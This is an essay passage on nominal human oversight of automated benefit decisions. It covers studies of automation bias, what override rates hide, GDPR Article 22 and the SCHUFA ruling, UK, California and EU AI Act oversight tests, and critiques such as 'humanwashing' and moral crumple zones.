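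Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to reject the recommendation. So a hurdle like Ruth's form does not always stop people from using their authority. De-Arteaga and colleagues did not run a controlled experiment, and many of the wrong scores were close to the right ones. But they studied real decisions about families, so their findings are more relevant to Ruth than a test with hotel reviews.

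Unlike Ruth, the hotline staff had information that did not depend on the faulty calculation. They knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's records themselves. The county also did not expect them to follow the score every time, because they had to consider more than risk.

GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) found that staff using the same tool also reduced the racial disparities in its recommendations, though most said they had not set out to do this. They used parents' records to understand the family's situation rather than counting every entry against the parents. One worker, for example, considered a prison sentence from ten years earlier irrelevant.

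Officials may also pay attention to some scores and not others. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones. If this is typical, an algorithm has most influence over the cases it rates as extreme, and measuring only how often officials follow it overall would hide this difference.

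Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) did not find a general automation bias among officials. In their experiments on public-sector decisions, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. This is good evidence that people don't defer to algorithms more than to human experts, though they could still follow both too readily. In one experiment, participants were also more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. An official with the same tendency would check some claimants' refusals less carefully than others', and this would not show in her overall override rate.

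### What a low override rate can hide

Wagner considers it "highly likely" that a human lacks sufficient agency if she only very rarely disagrees with the machine, and some regulators' guidance takes a similar view. To see why the rate is not enough, let e be the share of draft refusals that are wrong. Let d be the share of these that the official overturns, and f the share of correct refusals that she overturns by mistake. Then:

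override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

The software is wrong about 10% of the refusals Ruth reviews. She catches about 19% of those errors and never overturns a correct refusal, so she overturns 1.9% of refusals overall. A hypothetical colleague, Omar, handles simpler claims and has time to read every file. The software is wrong about only 2% of his refusals, and he catches every error, so he overturns 2%. A third official could reach 2% by overturning one refusal in 50 at random. The three override rates are almost identical, but only Omar has determinative authority over all his cases and uses it well.

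An official may also agree with the software because she reached the same conclusion herself. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, about 73% of participants' final answers matched the AI's. Those in the two-step group changed their minds about 35% of the time when the AI disagreed with their first answer. If the 73% applies to this group too, about 59 of every 100 first answers already matched the AI's and people switched to its answer in only about 14, so most of their agreement was not deference. *‘Just like I thought’* similarly found that Dutch police officers followed AI recommendations that fitted their professional judgement but did not trust the AI blindly.

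Requiring a minimum number of overrides would not help, because Ruth could meet it by overturning refusals at random. Green adds that if an algorithm is so unreliable that people must often overrule it, the office should improve it or stop using it.

To tell Ruth from Omar, the office could take a random sample of 100 refusals approved by Ruth and another of 100 approved by Omar, and give them to an experienced official who has plenty of time and cannot see the scores. About eight of Ruth's would be wrong, and none of Omar's. The chance of finding no errors in Ruth's sample is less than one in a thousand. Careful officials sometimes disagree about medical evidence, so the office would also need two of them to decide some of the same files independently. Their rate of disagreement would show how many apparent errors to expect even from good reviewers.

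Such an audit would show how many errors Ruth misses, but not why. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting who has the authority to intervene, when they should do so and how they record their reasons. When they applied it to hiring, they found a risk that two people formally responsible for oversight would each leave the job to the other. A benefit office could combine this kind of documentation with records of what its officials actually do.

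| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Minutes spent on each file and documents opened | Whether Ruth had a chance to form her own view |
| Test corrections entered on dummy files | Whether the letter changes when she changes the score |
| Overrides that managers reversed, and how they treated the official afterwards | Whether she can disagree without being punished |
| Written reasons for a sample of approvals and overrides | Whether she considered evidence beyond the score |
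| Deliberately wrong scores placed in her queue | How many errors she catches |

Using deliberately wrong scores would repeat what happened by accident in Allegheny County, except that the office would have to stop any wrong letters before they reached claimants. The office could then measure d directly. Officials who know about the test will probably read more carefully, so the test may overstate how many errors they caught before it began.

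## Is it lawful or right to let people believe a human decides?

Ruth signs 60 refusals a day but has time to read the evidence for only about 11 of them. The other claimants get the same signature, and many will assume she considered their case. Chugunova and Sele also asked whether it would be legally or ethically defensible to mislead people about human involvement. Under EU law, an organisation that fakes human involvement should gain no legal advantage from it. The law is less clear about an official like Ruth, who has real power but seldom uses it.

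### When a signature does not count

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as the refusal of a disability benefit does. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

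The word "solely" in Article 22 gives organisations a reason to involve a human in name only. If Ruth's signature alone turns a refusal into a human decision, the article no longer applies, and the claimant loses protections she would have had if the refusal had been openly automated.

European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in their 2018 guidelines. In a passage quoted by Brennan-Marquez and colleagues, they warn that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", for example by having a person routinely apply the machine's decisions without any actual influence on the result. Oversight has to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The authorities also ask organisations to record how far humans are involved and at what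 stage.

Ruth clearly influences the decisions on the 11 claims she reads. She routinely applies the software's decision to the other 49, so the guidelines suggest that those refusals are solely automated, even though she could have changed any of them. But the guidelines do not bind the courts, and a judge might give more weight to her power to change the refusals than to her routine acceptance of them.

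The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a related problem in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked what the score was based on, SCHUFA cited trade secrecy and explained its method only in general terms. It argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low enough score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges also wanted to close a gap in people's protection, because if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the bank would be unable to.

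Under this judgment, who made the decision depends on how heavily the lender relies on the score in practice, even if the lender has a formal right to ignore it. If the benefit office bought its scores from a company and its officials almost always followed them, the company's score of 41 would probably count as a decision in itself. The judgment is harder to apply when one office both runs the software and employs the official, because the case concerned two separate organisations.

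The court did not say how much reliance is too much. Ruth's colleague Omar reads every file carefully and agrees with the software 98% of the time because it is nearly always right. A court that looked only at how often officials follow the score might treat his decisions as automated too. The court would need evidence of how Omar and Ruth each work to tell them apart.

Article 22 may also change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that Article 22 would stop being a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise among member states appeared to drop this change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their position in October 2026, but the European Parliament had yet to agree its own, White reports in *EU member states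 finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The current Article 22 applies until the two reach a deal.

### Newer tests in the UK, California and the AI Act

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new wording, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act leaves "meaningful" largely undefined, but anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling (using software to evaluate someone's personal characteristics). Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

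The Act allows more automated decisions than Article 22 did, but it keeps tight restrictions on those that use sensitive data such as health records. A disability claim would usually fall under these restrictions. For any significant decision made without meaningful human involvement, the organisation must tell the person about it and let her make representations, contest the result and get a human to intervene.

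California has the most precise test of human involvement. In 2025, its privacy agency completed rules for businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. A business falls outside the rules if a human reviewer is sufficiently involved. She must know how to interpret and use the technology's output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on her analysis.

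If the reviewer fails the test, the business must tell people about the technology before using it and generally let them opt out. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human with the authority to overturn the decision. Businesses already using such technology must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules don't cover government agencies such as Ruth's office, but she would fail the test on the 49 files she doesn't read.

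By contrast, the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, mainly concerns how companies design "high-risk" AI systems. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system safely. Another part of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

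Only one rule in Article 14 makes a decision depend on what a human actually does. If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum if it would be disproportionate.

| Rule | What the human must know | What she must be able to do | What she must actually do |
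|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as the 2018 guidelines interpret it | Enough to be competent to change the decision | Change the decision | Consider all the relevant data and have a real influence on the result |
| UK Act of 2025 | Not specified | Not specified | Take a meaningful part in the decision |
| California's rules | How to interpret and use the output | Make or change the decision | Analyse the output and other relevant information |
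| AI Act, Article 14 | The system's capacities and limits, what its output means and the risk of automation bias | Disregard, override or reverse the output, and stop the system | Nothing specific, except when two people must confirm a biometric match |

An office could therefore satisfy most of Article 14 and still send out 49 unread refusals a day. Ruth might have excellent training, a clear display of the score and a button to reverse it, but no time to use them. Her lack of time might breach the separate duty to give overseers the support they need, but the Act sets no minimum time per case.

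These duties have not started yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, including assessing eligibility for public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in service by the starting date are exempt until someone changes their design significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A benefit office that installs scoring software in late 2026 and leaves it mostly unchanged could have more than three and a half years before the oversight rules apply to it.

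The delay is partly due to late technical standards for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, so companies still had no official standard for oversight.

### What the rules take for granted

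All of these tests assume that a person can judge the software's output independently. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, questions that assumption in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The paper lists common beliefs about human oversight that the EDPS considers too optimistic, but it does not interpret the law.

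A decision may be automated in practice even if a human supervises it. In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final decision about custody or rehabilitation, but they often followed the tool. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends that organisations presume a process is automated if the people in it rely heavily on a system's recommendations. This resembles the reasoning in the SCHUFA case, but the EDPS offers it as good-practice advice to prepare organisations for the possibility that the human will add little.

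People may also believe that the humans involved have the authority to decide. When the UK cancelled school exams in 2020, its exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust teachers' predicted grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. A student who heard that outside experts were advising Ofqual could easily have thought the experts could protect her.

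Competence does not guarantee independent judgment either. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. They became much less accurate when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience. These radiologists would meet any reasonable legal standard of expertise, and nothing stopped them from disagreeing with the AI.

The EDPS defines meaningful oversight more strictly than the legal tests do, requiring active involvement that improves the quality of the decisions. The participants who overruled an AI about fake hotel reviews and did worse than it would have done alone did not meet this standard, even though they had full authority and used it. Lawmakers may have good reasons not to require this much, because an official cannot know in advance whether her judgement will improve on the software's, and a claimant would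 struggle to prove that it did not. But a law that requires her only to consider the evidence and decide does not guarantee that her involvement will improve the decision.

### The case for a harmless appearance

Letting people believe a human decides might do more good than harm even where it is unlawful. The best argument for it is that it may persuade people to accept an algorithm that makes better decisions than the alternative, while the false belief seems to do them no harm.

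*Human oversight of AI*, an In-Mind article by the psychologist Markus Langer, the philosopher Kevin Baum and the legal scholar Johann Laux, describes two hospitals that use a fictional AI called DocBot to plan treatment. One hospital fully automates the plans, while doctors at the other review them. In this example, DocBot diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and doctors diagnose 80% correctly.

Now suppose that the doctors in the second hospital only sign the plans. Of 100 patients, 60 would accept an openly automated plan, 80 would accept one with a doctor's signature, and the rest insist on a doctor's own diagnosis. The number of extra correct diagnoses is then:

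extra patients who accept DocBot × (DocBot's accuracy − the doctors' accuracy) = 20 × (0.90 − 0.80) = 2

Two more patients get a correct diagnosis because of the signature. A defender of the practice could say that denying them this for the sake of honesty would be cruel.

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues, who named the practice skeuomorphic humanity, acknowledge that it may have benefits. Familiar rituals can help people use a new technology. They tell a story, which they admit may be apocryphal, about an American company whose cake mix sold poorly until it asked bakers to add fresh eggs, because people wanted to feel that they had baked the cake themselves. Ill or elderly people might also benefit psychologically from a care robot that seems human, and the authors accept that the impression of humanity could then remain desirable indefinitely, even after people get used to the robot.

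They also point out that the law sometimes protects appearances for their own sake. American judges must withdraw from a case if they merely appear biased, because the appearance alone can damage people's faith in the courts. This is a weak precedent for an empty signature, because judges must also be impartial, while the signature only makes it look as if a person decided.

The argument also assumes, probably wrongly in the case of users, that an organisation has to choose between an open algorithm that people reject and a disguised one that they accept. Dietvorst and colleagues got most of the extra uptake from a very small amount of real control, so an organisation may not need to fake any.

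Nobody would let claimants adjust their own scores, but they can be given an explanation. In Henning and Langenbach's experiment, an explanation improved perceived fairness more than a signature did. If honest methods work about as well as letting claimants believe a human decides, there is little to justify the deception.

### What acceptance means for a claimant

The DocBot calculation also depends on patients having a choice. A patient who distrusts an automated plan can go elsewhere, so persuading her to accept it may get her a better diagnosis. The benefit claimant gets the software's decision whether she accepts it or not. If Ruth's signature makes the claimant more accepting, the most likely effect is that she doesn't appeal.

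This may be good for her if the refusal is correct, because it spares her a hopeless appeal, but it is bad if the refusal is wrong. As an invented example, suppose 100 of every 1,000 refusals are wrong and everyone who appeals a wrong refusal wins. If 40 of those 100 people appeal when the letter describes an automated decision and 30 appeal when Ruth has signed it, ten people miss out on a benefit they are entitled to because of her signature. People who think a decision is fairer will not necessarily appeal less, but an organisation that defends the signature because it makes people accept decisions needs to check whether those decisions are correct.

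Brennan-Marquez and colleagues describe another way people lose the chance to contest a decision. The apparent human works as a bait-and-switch, because people expect her to hear their complaint and then find that she can do nothing about it. They may also complain about the wrong thing. A claimant who thinks Ruth misjudged her medical evidence will write to explain how much pain she is in. If she knew software had produced the score, she might ask which documents it used and find that her specialist's letter was missing.

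Her legal rights can depend on the same knowledge. In the EU, people have a right to human intervention when a decision about them is solely automated, but a claimant who sees a signature has no reason to think that hers was. The guidelines may forbid fabricated human involvement, but she will not complain if she believes the involvement was real. Enforcement then depends on regulators, whistleblowers or charities that see many cases.

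This objection is stronger when more is at stake. It has little force against a phone camera's shutter click, which nobody needs to appeal. A care robot that seems human is a harder case, because a patient might tell it about new symptoms, believing that a nurse is listening. But the hospital could prevent most of the harm by making sure that a nurse receives the message. Similarly, the benefit office could make sure that appeals reach someone with the power and time to change the decision.

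### Trust that doesn't depend on quality

A signature persuades patients equally well whether DocBot is good or bad. If DocBot were right about only 70% of patients, the same 20 extra people would accept it, and the calculation would become:

20 × (0.70 − 0.80) = −2

Two more patients would now get a wrong diagnosis. The signature helps people only when the algorithm is better than the alternative, and they can't tell from the signature whether it is.

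The central worry in Langer, Baum and Laux's In-Mind article is that a human's presence can make an AI system seem more trustworthy without improving it. Patients may believe that a doctor corrects the errors of DocBot, a diagnostic AI, and can explain and change its diagnoses. If the doctor only signs off on them, these beliefs are false. Patients then trust DocBot for the wrong reasons, even if it is excellent, and they will go on trusting it if it gets worse.

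Even a well-meaning hospital that promised to use the signature only with accurate systems would be judging its own software, and it saves money if patients accept DocBot. A hospital that openly automates care at least has a reason to publish DocBot's record, because it needs to win over reluctant patients. Most of Bigman and Gray's participants chose the computer over the surgeon once the computer's record was clearly better, so if DocBot has such a record, the hospital may not need to hide the automation.

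Langer, Baum and Laux overstate the evidence that human involvement makes people more willing to adopt AI. They call it strong, but one of their sources is Reis and colleagues' work on digital medical advice, in which a doctor's involvement did not help. Other experiments have had mixed results. Unwarranted trust is a real risk where a human does reassure people, as the brief reviews by judges did, but adding a human's name does not always reassure them.

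The same uncertainty weakens the case for apparent control. If putting a person's name on a decision does not increase acceptance, it brings no benefit that could excuse the deception.

### A debate that never happens

The objections so far concern harm to individuals. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues also think false appearances damage public decisions about automation. They distinguish several situations that look identical from outside. If software ought to decide disability claims, the office should say openly that software decides them. If a human ought to decide them, the office needs to hire more officials. Or automation with a human face may be the best arrangement.

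Voters cannot debate this while they think that Ruth decides. If a newspaper reports a series of wrongful refusals, they may call for better training for officials when the software is at fault. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues describe the reverse mistake on social media. Users who believe that software moderates a platform blame automation for decisions they dislike, even if human reviewers made them and more automation might have been the remedy.

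A defender could reply that democracies sometimes approve of concealment in general while hiding the particular instances. Voters know that the police use unmarked cars, for example, but not which cars they are. A parliament could similarly debate and permit nominal signatures on benefit letters. But unmarked cars still work when everyone knows about them, because drivers slow down if any car might be a police car. A signature is supposed to reassure claimants that a person considered their case, and it would probably reassure them less if parliament had announced that signatures were often nominal.

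### The person who takes the blame

Apparent control can also harm the person who appears to have it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares such people to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When a system fails, the nearest human takes the blame, even if she had little power to prevent the failure, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

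One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel led the operators to think the valve was closed, but it showed only that the system had signaled it to close. The operators were formally in charge of the reactor and received much of the early blame.

Crootof and colleagues' "liability sponge" describes much the same role. Elish's account also explains why the blame seems natural. Investigators work backwards from an accident and reach the operator's last action long before they reach a designer's choice of light. Ruth's signature has the same effect on a claimant. Hers is the only name on the letter, so the claimant complains about her rather than about the managers who gave her six minutes per file.

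The arrangement is worse if the human also believes she has control. An official whose corrections the system secretly discarded might feel guilty about refusals she could never have prevented, just as the social media users blamed themselves when a sham setting disappointed them. She also could not protect herself, as Ruth could, by keeping a record of how little time she had.

An organisation could reduce this harm by accepting responsibility in writing for the software's errors. The SCHUFA judgment goes partway by making the company that produces a decisive score answerable for it. But neither solution helps much if the public knows only the official's name. The EDPS warns that adding a human should not deflect accountability, but a nominal signature does this almost automatically.

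### Humanwashing

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) adapt the term "greenwashing", which describes companies exaggerating how green their products are. They use "humanwashing" to mean language that makes an AI system sound safer by mentioning a human without explaining what the human does. They mainly criticize the phrase "human in the loop".

They trace part of the problem to two meanings of "loop". In robotics, a control loop carries information from sensors to a controller and instructions back to the machine, so a human in the loop can change what the machine does. In everyday speech, keeping a colleague in the loop means telling her what is happening, usually without expecting her to do anything. When an organisation says it has a human in the loop, the public may think the official can change the decision when she is only kept informed. Ruth has formal control over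 the 49 unread claims, but in practice the software keeps her informed of decisions that go ahead without her.

Wilson and colleagues suggest that anyone who comes across the phrase ask whether the human helps train the system or takes part in its decisions. If she takes part in decisions, they suggest asking what effect she has and whether there is evidence of it. If she has no evident effect, they consider the phrase likely to be humanwashing.

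By that standard, even Omar's office might look guilty until it showed that his few changes correct real errors. This seems a reasonable demand of an organisation that advertises its human oversight, but it would be too harsh on one that has just introduced a process and has no results yet.

Wilson and colleagues also argue that the law encourages humanwashing. They note that the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission has since withdrawn, excluded some systems in which a human played a role. A company could therefore have benefited from saying that a human was involved without explaining what the human did. They see a similar loophole in the GDPR's word "solely", though they exaggerate when they suggest that decisions with human involvement have no GDPR protection. People can request their personal data regardless of how an organisation makes its decisions. The human's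 role mainly affects the special rights about automated decisions.

Their paper is a critique of language and has no data on how people understand the phrase. Many people may already hear it as an empty assurance, as Aljuneidi and colleagues' participants seemed to when they asked for oversight that was more than symbolic. If so, the phrase would deceive fewer people, but it would still let an organisation look responsible without changing anything.

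### Would telling people be enough?

If the main fault in apparent control is deception, an organisation might fix it by telling people the truth, though that depends on how much it tells them. "An official approved this decision with the help of software" is accurate for all 60 of Ruth's letters, but most readers would still picture her studying the evidence.

The law does not require much more than that. Under the GDPR, organisations must tell people about solely automated decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic involved. The AI Act will also require organisations to tell people when a listed high-risk system helps make a decision about them. Neither law clearly obliges the benefit office to reveal that an official spent two minutes on a claim, unless a regulator or court treats the decision as solely automated.

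Disclosure also has to describe both the human's and the machine's roles correctly. In 2018, Google demonstrated Duplex, an assistant that phoned businesses to make bookings and sounded like a person. After criticism, Google promised that Duplex would identify itself as automated. But it later told the New York Times that about a quarter of Duplex calls began with a human caller, and that a human stepped in during about 15% of the automated ones. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues point out that the deception went in both directions, because the software passed for a person and some people passed for the software. A standard announcement that the caller was automated would have been wrong for many of those calls.

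Even accurate disclosure will leave some people deceived. A patient with dementia may forget within minutes that her care robot is a machine. Her family could consent for her, as families do with other aspects of care, but they are not the ones being deceived.

Full disclosure would make the benefit office's practice honest. The letter could say: "Software scored your claim at 41. An official approved this letter without reading your medical evidence. You can ask for an official to read it." Claimants who read this would understand Ruth's role. Her signature might still reassure those who valued the courtesy of a named contact, but probably not those who valued her judgement. An organisation that relies on people misunderstanding the signature would lose its benefit by explaining it.

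The honest letter also leaves some of the other problems unsolved. Angry claimants would still phone Ruth, although they would have less reason to blame her. Claims would still be wrongly refused, although claimants would know what to ask for. A claimant who needs a disability benefit cannot take her claim to a competing office, so telling her how the process works does not mean she has agreed to it.

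The sentence that offers a proper reading helps her most, but it also takes the most staff time. If a third of the 49 claimants asked for a reading each day, officials would have about 16 more files to read. At 20 minutes each, that is 320 minutes, nearly another official's whole working day. The office would get some of that time back, because some of those claimants would otherwise have appealed.
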